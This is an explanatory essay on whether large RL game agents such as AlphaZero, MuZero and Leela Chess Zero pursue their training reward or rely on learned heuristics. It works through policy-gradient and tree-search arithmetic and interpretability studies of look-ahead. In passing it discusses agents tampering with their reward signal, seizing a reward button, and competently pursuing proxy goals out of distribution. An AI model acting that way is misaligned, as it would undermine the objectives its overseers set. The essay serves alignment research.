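# Did large-scale deep reinforcement learning agents behave like unified reward maximizers?

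## What it would mean for a trained agent to maximize reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a chessboard, a video game or a simulated maze. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment changes in response. The training process assigns a number, the reward, to a step or an outcome. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The sum of the rewards over one episode, such as a single game, is the return, and training adjusts the agent so that its returns tend to rise.

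Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network, often with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Many systems also train a value function, which predicts the return from a given position onward. A chess program receives its reward only when the game ends, but its value function can estimate the return from the position at move 20, giving a number close to +1 if similar positions mostly led to wins. Training for a two-sided game also requires an opponent. One common solution is self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

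Systems built along these lines reached or passed the level of top human players in the late 2010s. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so at chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind's AlphaStar at the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five at the team game Dota 2. Such an agent might be described as a unified reward maximizer, meaning that its choices in all situations can be explained by one objective, its training reward, and its predictions of what will raise that reward. The rival description is a collection of context-bound heuristics, which are learned responses that work in the situations that shaped them and that the agent does not adjust when they stop serving the objective.

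Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) opens with a standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks that many people, including experts, mistakenly read such sentences as descriptions of the trained agent.

### One training step

A single update, worked by hand, shows where the reward enters. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to how much better than expected they turned out. As OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* explains, they start from J, the expected return of a policy π with parameters θ, and move θ a small distance in the direction that raises J. The simplest formula for that direction, which also appears in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, is:

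∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

Here τ is one episode played with the current policy, and R(τ) is its return. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make that action more probable. E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. A computer cannot play them all, so it estimates the average from a batch.

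A simple example is a game that lasts one step and offers two actions, A and B. The policy has one score for each action. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The learning rate, which scales each update to the scores, is 0.1. The agent samples A and earns a reward of 1.

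The log-probability of A rises with A's score at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and falls with B's score at the same rate. Multiplying by the reward and the learning rate gives a change of +0.05 to A's score and −0.05 to B's. The new probability of A is e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05), or about 0.525.

Practical systems credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. They also usually subtract a baseline, most often the value function's prediction, which reduces the noise in the estimate. If the value function had predicted 0.5, the same success would have changed each score by only 0.025, and if it had predicted 1, the scores would not have changed.

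This step doesn't require the policy to represent reward. The training code used the 1 as a multiplier, and the only effect on the policy was a slight change in its two scores. A policy made of two numbers is too small to represent reward. A large network is big enough and might learn to use such a representation, but the update works equally well without one. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from March 2026, includes the extreme case of a policy that memorizes a good action for every training situation, like a look-up table, and collects high reward with no concept of reward.

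### Selecting for reward and aiming at it

Training selects for reward, which follows more or less from how the algorithm works. The claim that the trained policy aims at reward is about what a particular network has learned, and it needs separate evidence. Turner's essay attacks the habit of inferring the second claim from the first.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The agent does not need to represent reward explicitly or perform any search to meet this definition. Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot to put away trash by pressing a button each time it succeeds. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash, bins and arm movements, so the button presses strengthen those computations. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, Turner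 sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations about getting the button pressed. A robot that cares about tidy rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would retrain the robot into something that no longer tidies.

Turner rejects the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it favours those that collect the most. By the same argument, evolution should have produced animals that pursue genetic fitness as such, because it selected for genetic fitness, but it did not. He also gives an example closer to machine learning, in which an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so the reward record cannot favour any of the three over the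 others.

The evolution example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails for neural networks. In the red-object case, "seek reward" remains one of several candidates. Turner goes further and predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. This prediction depends on his model of how networks learn, and he concedes that he is not certain of that model. In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi endorses the narrower point that nobody can assume reward maximization by definition. He later added that reward-seeking behaviour is compatible with this point, and that he considers various forms of such behaviour very likely.

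In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods and names REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent does not use a model of its environment to look ahead before it acts. The restriction matters because some of the game-playing systems do look ahead, and people still dispute whether AlphaZero is an exception to Turner's argument.

### Rewards that training never finds

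Turner also argued, in reply to a reader who thought otherwise, that agents often fail to maximize reward even on their training data. For example, they die in video games and miss expert tricks. He then imagined a glitch in StarCraft II that would give AlphaStar a million units of reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. A policy that maximized training reward would perform the sequence in every game. Training would not produce that policy in any realistic time, because updates come only from what the agent has actually done.

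Even if the policy gave each of the 300 correct actions a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence would come up about once in 50 trillion attempts. The E in the formula averages over every possible episode, including those that reach the glitch, but the batch of games that the computer plays does not include them. Turner also suspects that a policy may settle on familiar strategies so fast that its chance of ever hitting the glitch shrinks as training goes on, though he says he has not checked the mathematics.

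This hypothetical example refutes the idea that training finds the policy with the highest possible reward. The policy could still be pursuing reward as well as it knows how, just as a person who badly wants money will walk past a buried chest of gold if they don't know it is there.

A weaker form of the reader's reply therefore still holds. A policy may behave much like a reward maximizer in the situations it trained on, because the updates shaped its behavior there. An observer who assumes that the agent is after reward will often predict it well in those situations. Järviniemi, too, accepts "trained models get high reward" as a first approximation. Turner finds the claim too weak to constrain his predictions, and would rather ask which proxies for reward the network has learned. In training, pursuing a proxy may produce exactly the same actions as pursuing reward. The actions then differ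 only out of distribution, in situations unlike those met in training, so experiments on goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal other than the rewarded one) test agents there.

What a network learns also depends on where it starts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* argues that the learned solution can depend heavily on which strategies the network happens to explore first. *Physics of RL* models a competition between reasoning about reward and local skills that work without it. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective or if the network improves faster when using it. More varied training favors reward-seeking further, provided that it has an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The model's assumptions are admittedly unrealistic, and its author warns against taking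 the details too seriously. If the main result holds, an agent trained on one game is less likely to seek reward than one trained on thousands of different tasks.

### Four questions and the evidence for each

"Does the agent maximize reward?" runs together four questions:

1. Does one objective explain the agent's choices?
2. Is that objective the training reward?
3. Does the agent choose by predicting consequences?
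4. Does the agent seek the reward signal itself?

The answers to these questions can differ for the same agent. An agent that heads for red objects wherever it finds them has a single objective, but the wrong one. A look-up table of perfect moves makes the best move for reward in every position it covers, but it predicts nothing. One reader's comment on *Physics of RL* similarly separates foresight from an interest in the reward process. A far-sighted agent may treat the scoring rules as fixed and plan only within them, while an agent without foresight might stumble on a way to tamper with its reward, get reinforced for it, and do it more and more. A unified reward maximizer needs foresight and the right objective, but it need not care about the number in the training code. For example, a chess program that aims at checkmate would qualify because checkmate is the event that earns the reward.

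A high win rate is not enough to establish that an agent is a unified reward maximizer. The win rate is an average over the games that the agent's opponents happened to bring about. If the agent always loses against a formation that arises in one game in a hundred, this flaw lowers its win rate by at most one percentage point. An agent could also reach the same win rate whether it wanted to win or had learned habits that usually win, and whether it calculated its moves or recalled them. A low win rate isn't evidence against a single objective either, since a beginner at chess may lose often while wanting only to win.

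Evidence on whether an agent pursues a single objective comes mainly from unfamiliar situations. An agent that is trying to win should still choose moves that help it win, as far as its knowledge allows, while one that relies on habits should play badly where those habits no longer fit. The hardest test is deliberate exploitation, in which an opponent studies the agent or trains against it to find positions it handles badly. Losing such a game does not by itself show that the agent relies on habits, because a maximizer can also lose if it predicts wrongly. Losing repeatedly in the same way adds little evidence, because a network that has stopped training tends to repeat its mistakes. A loss is stronger evidence against maximization when the agent shows elsewhere that it had the knowledge to avoid it.

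To test whether an agent's objective is the training reward, researchers have to separate the reward from the things that usually accompany it. They can move the rewarded object from its usual place and watch where the agent goes. They can also change the reward and train again, but that mostly shows what training selects for. Changing the reward without further training has no effect on a policy that never receives the reward as an input, which is evidence against the idea that the agent watches its score and adjusts. Some agents do observe a description of their goal or their recent rewards. Changing the reward is a much better test for these agents, because their behaviour should change with it.

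An agent's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it predicts consequences, because it can make the same move from memory or by calculation. To help find out, researchers can look inside the network for activity that encodes future positions, then alter that activity and see whether the chosen action changes to match. The alteration matters because a network may carry information about the future without that information affecting its actions.

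Under Turner's definition, a test of whether an agent pursues the reward signal itself must give the agent a choice between the reward and the task, and some way to get one without the other. An ordinary game of Go offers no such choice, because no legal move raises the reward except by helping to win.

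## AlphaZero: search aimed at winning

AlphaZero is the strongest candidate for a reward maximizer among the famous game-playing agents, because it compares possible futures before it moves. DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported that the chess copy won 155 and lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The shogi copy won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and the Go copy won 61% against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

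AlphaZero combines a neural network, which learns from experience, with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that programmers wrote and that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The search is designed to choose moves by predicting their consequences, so we don't have to look inside the network to know that AlphaZero does this. Researchers have used a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, to study whether such a network also learns to look ahead on its own.

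### How the search picks a move

The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The policy output, p, gives a probability for each legal move. The value output, v, is AlphaZero's value function, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the game's result for the player whose turn it is.

The search starts from the current position and builds a tree of positions that could follow. Each simulation walks down the tree, choosing moves for both players, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position once, and the search passes the value back up the path. For every move a from a position s, the tree keeps three numbers: the visit count N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) of the positions found below that move, and the prior P(s, a), which is the probability that the policy output gave it. At each step, the simulation follows the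 move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

AlphaZero inherited this rule from AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives it in full. The constant c controls how much the search explores, and the sum under the root counts all visits to moves from s. The second term is large for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move's visits increase, so in the long run the search chooses moves by their average value.

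Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from the current position. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.30; move B 15 times, with an average of 0.25; and move C 5 times, with an average of 0.10. Their priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores are about 0.36 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.43 for C, so the next simulation goes through B, although A has the highest average value. If that simulation reaches a bad position, with a value of −0.55, B's average drops to 0.20 and its score to about 0.38, so the following simulation goes through C.

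After the simulations finish, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and it mixes random noise into the priors for the current position so that every legal move has some chance of being tried.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds by entering the bare network in a tournament, where it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. It earned an Elo rating of 3,055. Adding search, which compares possible continuations, raised the same network's rating by 2,130 points to 5,185. On that scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Even without tree search, the network's learned responses made it only slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

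### What the network learns from each game

AlphaZero's training data come from self-play, 44 million games of it in chess, with 800 simulations for each move. When a game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program stores each position together with z and with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

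l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the value output for differing from the game's result. The second penalises the policy output for differing from the search's visit shares. The third penalises large parameters, and its constant c is unrelated to the c in the search rule.

The reward z appears only in the first term. If the search gave 600 of its 800 visits to one move, 150 to another and 50 to a third, the policy output learns to give them probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. It gets the same target whether the player went on to win or lose that game. This differs from the policy-gradient update described earlier, in which the return directly multiplies the change to the policy. In AlphaZero, the result trains the value output, the value output guides later searches, and the policy output copies those searches. (The two outputs do share most of the network, so errors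 in predicting the result also change features that the policy uses.)

The policy output is therefore trained to imitate the search, and only the search compares outcomes. Imitation improves play because the search usually finds stronger moves than the policy it started from. Once the network has learned to predict those moves, the next search starts from a stronger policy.

### Winning by half a point

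The reward determines which outcomes AlphaZero's search prefers. In Go, AlphaZero earns +1 for any win, whether by half a point or by 50, and −1 for a loss. Suppose move X wins by 1 point with probability 0.99, and move Y wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. X is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and Y is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a search with accurate estimates chooses X, although X's winning margin is 19 points smaller. A program rewarded for its margin would choose Y. If losses were equally large after either move, they would have to average more than 450 points for that program to prefer X, and a Go board has only 361 points.

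AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. Chess games can also end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead. A certain draw, worth 0, therefore scores higher than a gamble that wins 45% of the time and loses 55%, worth −0.10.

The earlier AlphaGo programs also aimed to win regardless of the margin. In May 2017, one of them beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. At the press conference, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and takes the path to victory it estimates is most certain (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). His statement matches the design. The score alone would be weak evidence that AlphaGo ignored the margin, because two evenly matched players can also finish half a point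 apart.

AlphaGo's endgames are more revealing. Michael Redmond, an American professional who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, reportedly often found the winning side letting a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point, without ever losing the game that way. Hassabis's explanation does not fully explain this, because those moves did not make the win any safer. A better explanation is that AlphaGo was indifferent between moves that all won for certain. The values of such moves are all close to 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer any of them, and the choice depends on the priors and small errors in the estimates. A program that also valued territory for its own sake would have kept the points.

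Early in training, AlphaGo Zero pursued something other than winning. After three hours, its games centred on capturing stones, much like a human beginner's. After 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights at once, and the example that Silver and colleagues chose ended in a half-point win for White. Capturing stones is a useful proxy for winning against a beginner, and training weakened this focus as the opponent improved. In chess, AlphaZero gave up pieces in several games for a long-term advantage, which is also evidence against a fixed attachment to material.

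New strategies are weaker evidence about the objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects David Silver's recollections of two well-known cases. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line, though players learn to use only the third or fourth. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences that humans had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. Dharna and colleagues attribute such inventions to "reward-maximizing agents". But a training process that strengthens whatever wins will also produce new habits, so the inventions show only that these programs were not limited to human conventions.

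### Playing from behind

The same arithmetic favours risk when a program is losing. Suppose a quiet move wins 5% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while a wild one wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 40 points. Their values are −0.90 and −0.80, so the program should play the wild move, because losing by 40 points counts the same as losing by half a point.

AlphaGo played less well in its best-known game from behind. In March 2016, after three straight losses, Lee Sedol won the fourth game of their match. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) recounts that AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee's brilliant move 78, made a mistake at move 79, and resigned after move 180. Anders Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out two of AlphaGo's later moves, 87 and 161, both of which were threats. A good gamble in a lost position sets the opponent a hard problem, but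 Lee could easily answer these threats, and playing them lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities.

Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, attributes the threat to the way the search averages its simulations. Some simulations follow the opponent's correct answer, but others follow replies that ignore the threat, and those score very well for AlphaGo. Suppose the correct answer leaves AlphaGo at −0.90, while a reply that ignores the threat gives AlphaGo a won game, worth +1. If 10% of the visits go to replies that ignore the threat, the average is −0.81 + 0.10 = −0.71. The threat then scores higher than a quiet move worth −0.85, although the threat is worth −0.90 against any competent opponent.

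Kierulf would prefer minimax here, a calculation that assumes the opponent always finds the best reply. AlphaZero kept the averaging. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that a neural network makes occasional large errors in judging positions, which averaging over many positions tends to cancel, while minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree. Averaging can produce the kind of illusion that Kierulf describes, but this should fade with a longer search, because the selection rule sends more and more simulations to the opponent's best reply.

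If Kierulf is right, moves 87 and 161 came from a bad forecast and are not evidence of a second objective. He inferred this from the moves and from how MCTS generally works. His diagnosis is also about the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which judged positions partly by playing them out quickly with a crude policy. Later versions dropped that step.

SmartGo avoids such moves with a trick. When it is behind, it adjusts the komi (the points that compensate the second player) in its own calculations until it seems to have a good chance of winning. It then plays sensible moves towards a narrow loss, which can become a win if the opponent makes a mistake. When a program forecasts badly, this can win more games than aiming directly for a win. Kierulf doubts that the trick would suit AlphaGo, whose value network learned to estimate who is ahead but not by how many points.

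### The dispute over what AlphaZero optimizes

In a September 2023 note, Turner limited his essay's analysis to model-free methods. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, treats AlphaZero as a clear example of a system that analysis does not cover. In *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free*, Branwen describes the program as planning to the end of the game, where a hardwired function assigns reward for a win or a loss. He argues that this reward is the program's optimization target. He also quotes Turner's remark that certain algorithms "do optimize the reward".

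Turner replied that his remark had been about algorithms that run their search on the reward itself, and that AlphaZero works differently. Training gives AlphaZero a learned evaluation of positions, which the search amplifies. Turner thinks the combined system could be aiming at something that only correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He would agree with Branwen if the system relied mostly on searching on the reward directly. He also thinks the essay's lesson applies beyond the model-free case, although its analysis covers only that case.

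Branwen regards the network as a cache of earlier search results that saves time. Given enough simulations, MCTS would explore the whole game tree and score every finished game by its true result, so the network's errors would stop mattering. The system would then stop capturing pieces when that did not help, and would even lose on purpose if losing earned more reward.

The algorithm supports part of each account. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, and Silver and colleagues specify in their 2017 preprint that the search uses those rules to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. The true reward therefore affects AlphaZero's decisions during play. Late in a game, the search may be comparing real results, as Branwen describes.

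Earlier in the game it almost never does. A training search runs 800 simulations, each of which adds at most one position to the tree. An empty Go board allows 361 first moves and 360 replies to each, or about 130,000 positions after two moves. Simulations this early stop far short of a finished game, and every number the search compares is a forecast by the network. For most of the game, then, AlphaZero maximizes a learned prediction of the result.

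No computer can search far enough for Branwen's argument about the whole game tree to apply, but the argument suggests a test. If the search is aimed at winning, more search should bring more wins, whereas a search aimed at capturing pieces should mostly bring more captures. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's playing strength improved more with extra thinking time than Stockfish's or Elmo's did. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's forecasts track winning in the positions that such games usually reach, but it doesn't guarantee that they do so in unusual positions.

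AlphaGo Zero's trouble with ladders supports Turner's view. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the entire board, and reading one is among the first things human players learn. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training, even though it had the exact rules and 1,600 simulations per move. A search can follow only a few long lines, so it relies on the network to select the right ones.

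Suppose someone reversed the scoring inside a fully trained AlphaZero's search, so that a finished win counted −1 and a finished loss +1, but left the network unchanged. In the opening, the program would still play to win, because its simulations would return only the network's old forecasts. Near the end, once simulations reached finished games, it would start trying to lose. With unlimited search, it would play to lose from the first move. Branwen's description fits the program with unlimited search, while Turner's fits the opening of a game on real hardware.

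Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner counts winning as one of the things that merely accompany reward, but no legal move in Go can achieve one without the other. AlphaZero's search also cannot find another route to the reward, such as tampering with the computer that keeps the score, however long it runs, because it simulates only the board and the rules.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

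AlphaZero's predictions of who will win can be wrong, but its search always computes the correct position after a move because DeepMind supplied the rules. Its successor, MuZero, also has to learn the effects of moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls MuZero's model "value-equivalent" because it learns only to predict rewards, values and good policies, and need not reproduce what the game looks like. MuZero's search runs entirely inside this model. Unlike AlphaZero's network, MuZero's explicitly predicts reward, and the search uses that prediction to compare actions.

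*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched superhuman planning programs at the board games and outperformed the best model-free agents on 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, where training used 50 simulations per search, performance rose until about 100 simulations, then levelled off and slipped slightly. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to the learned model being less accurate for Atari than for Go, which would mean that extra search in Atari soon stops helping because it relies on unreliable predictions.

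*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines where those forecasts fail. In one set of experiments, the researchers used MuZero's model to predict the returns of various policies. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data, and they were especially inaccurate for policies the model had not encountered in training.

A second set of experiments tested planning. The researchers ran the search with MuZero's learned model and with a perfect model of the same environment. They also compared the usual guidance from the policy output with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. In Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft), planning with the learned model and enough simulations improved on the policy output alone. But without the policy's guidance,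 the learned model generally fell further behind the perfect one, except in the Atari game Breakout.

Besides saving time, the policy output keeps the search among actions that resemble past behaviour, where the model is accurate, and this limits how much better a plan the search can find. These were small tasks, and the size of the effect may be different in a game like Go. Still, the results describe an agent that is partly a unified maximizer and partly a set of context-bound heuristics. MuZero always picks actions by their predicted return, but its predictions are reliable mainly in the situations its policy has already led it into.

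## Leela Chess Zero and Sokoban: planning inside the network

AlphaZero and MuZero compare possible futures because programmers wrote a search procedure that does so. With the search switched off, the network has to turn a position into a move in a single pass. It may do this by recognising patterns in which a certain move is usually good, or it may have learned to work out some consequences during that pass. The moves alone don't show which it does, so researchers have looked inside two game-playing networks, one from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, and one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

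*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy output without search. Even then, the network reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned from games that an earlier Leela model had played with search, so its policy output imitates search, as AlphaZero's does. A network that can look ahead, doing part of the search itself, should predict the search's choices better.

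The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and revises the lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

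To test this, they needed positions where simple pattern matching would pick the wrong move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the larger Leela network solved and a smaller one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

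### Three tests for a future move

The first test, activation patching, replaces part of the network's activations with those from a different position. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example by removing a piece. They picked alterations that strongly affected the larger network's choice but hardly affected the smaller one's. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original run, and let the network finish its computation.

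They measured the damage in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The square that differs between the two versions and the square where the first move lands naturally matter a lot too. Replacing the activations on the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

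The second test disables single attention links. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square, where the network uses it to choose the first move. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that link to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

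They also found heads that mostly link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles whose solutions ran beyond the third move, blocking the matching heads lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after it lands.

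The third test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

The other two tests show that the network also uses such information, because its choice changed when Jenner and colleagues altered the activations or the links. The three tests are good evidence that, in difficult tactical positions, the network's choice depends on later moves. They don't show that it compares several possible lines, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. They also provide little evidence about ordinary positions, where the network may not need to look ahead.

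Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer move sequences. Information about the fifth move often affected the choice of the first. Probes could also detect the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but with low accuracy. The layer-12 head that carries information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth, so the network seems to have learned a more general mechanism than a separate one for each distance.

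Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as expected if it were comparing the two lines. But the results varied widely with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. This variation suggests mechanisms suited to common tactics rather than a search that works equally well everywhere, and Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

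### Solutions that later layers override

A network that looks ahead may still not use the result in its final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read out the top-ranked move in Leela's network after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the policy output. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but a different move ranked first at the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

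They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves were on the board, so the network could finish the winning line if someone else started it.

In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two by sacrificing the queen on b1. After the next-to-last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 57% and a quiet pawn move to b5 has 9%. In the final output, the sacrifice has 36.0% and the pawn move has 36.1%, so the network plays the pawn move, which loses. Leela's value output gives Black a 99.3% chance of winning in the position after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

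Most of the forgotten puzzles follow this pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Because the filters tend to select sacrifices, a general set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involve a sacrifice. In 97.0% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

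The value output usually indicates a win only after the correct move has been played, so that last figure does not necessarily mean that the policy output fails to reflect an evaluation the network has already made. In the puzzle position, the value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. Using the more accurate evaluation requires running the network again on the positions that follow, as an outside search does.

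Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The third move's landing square and the layer-12 link again had unusually large effects.

A correct move may come first at some layer by luck, since many of the solutions are checks or captures and some early layers favour captures whether or not they work. To test whether the solutions depended on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the next-to-last layer. Cutting the layer-12 link knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Look-ahead was necessary for some of these solutions. The true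 share could be higher, because information can also travel by other routes, but the test doesn't show that look-ahead produced most of them.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To measure this preference, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with separate hand-written scores for features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change these scores. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

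They then tried to weaken this preference by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the network runs. They found the change to the activations that would make the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change at the next-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On the general set, the same change made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Random changes helped much less.

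This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but that preference does not explain every recovered puzzle. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set whose solutions had never ranked first at any layer, so it does more than release solutions the network had already found. It probably makes the network favour bold moves in general, which chess puzzles tend to reward. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their steering merely favoured checks, captures or sacrifices, and found that it worked better than this alone would predict. They do not know how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran the steering and link-cutting experiments on only one.

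The last layer usually improves the network's play, so it cannot simply be removed. In a tournament between the moves read from different layers, the next-to-last layer earned an Elo rating of 1,670 and the full network 2,268. Caution is generally sound in chess, but it hurts the network in the rare positions where only a sacrifice wins.

The preference for safe play is therefore a context-bound heuristic that persists even when it hinders winning. The forgotten puzzles are also stronger evidence against maximization than ordinary mistakes, because the network often contained the information needed to solve them. A network can contain both a planner and habits that compete with it, and the planner doesn't always determine the move, so finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't establish that it chooses its moves by looking ahead.

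### What outside search repairs

Leela normally plays with a search like AlphaZero's, and Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search would correct these mistakes. When the search is limited to one position, the program plays the network's top move, so by definition it solves none of the forgotten puzzles. It solved 53.7% with 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. When the policy output gives the correct move a low probability, the search takes longer to find it but rarely misses it.

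Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search with the settings that had produced the network's training games, to see what the policy output would have learned to copy. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to favour the correct move. They think the positions most likely never came up, so the network applied a preference that had worked well in other positions.

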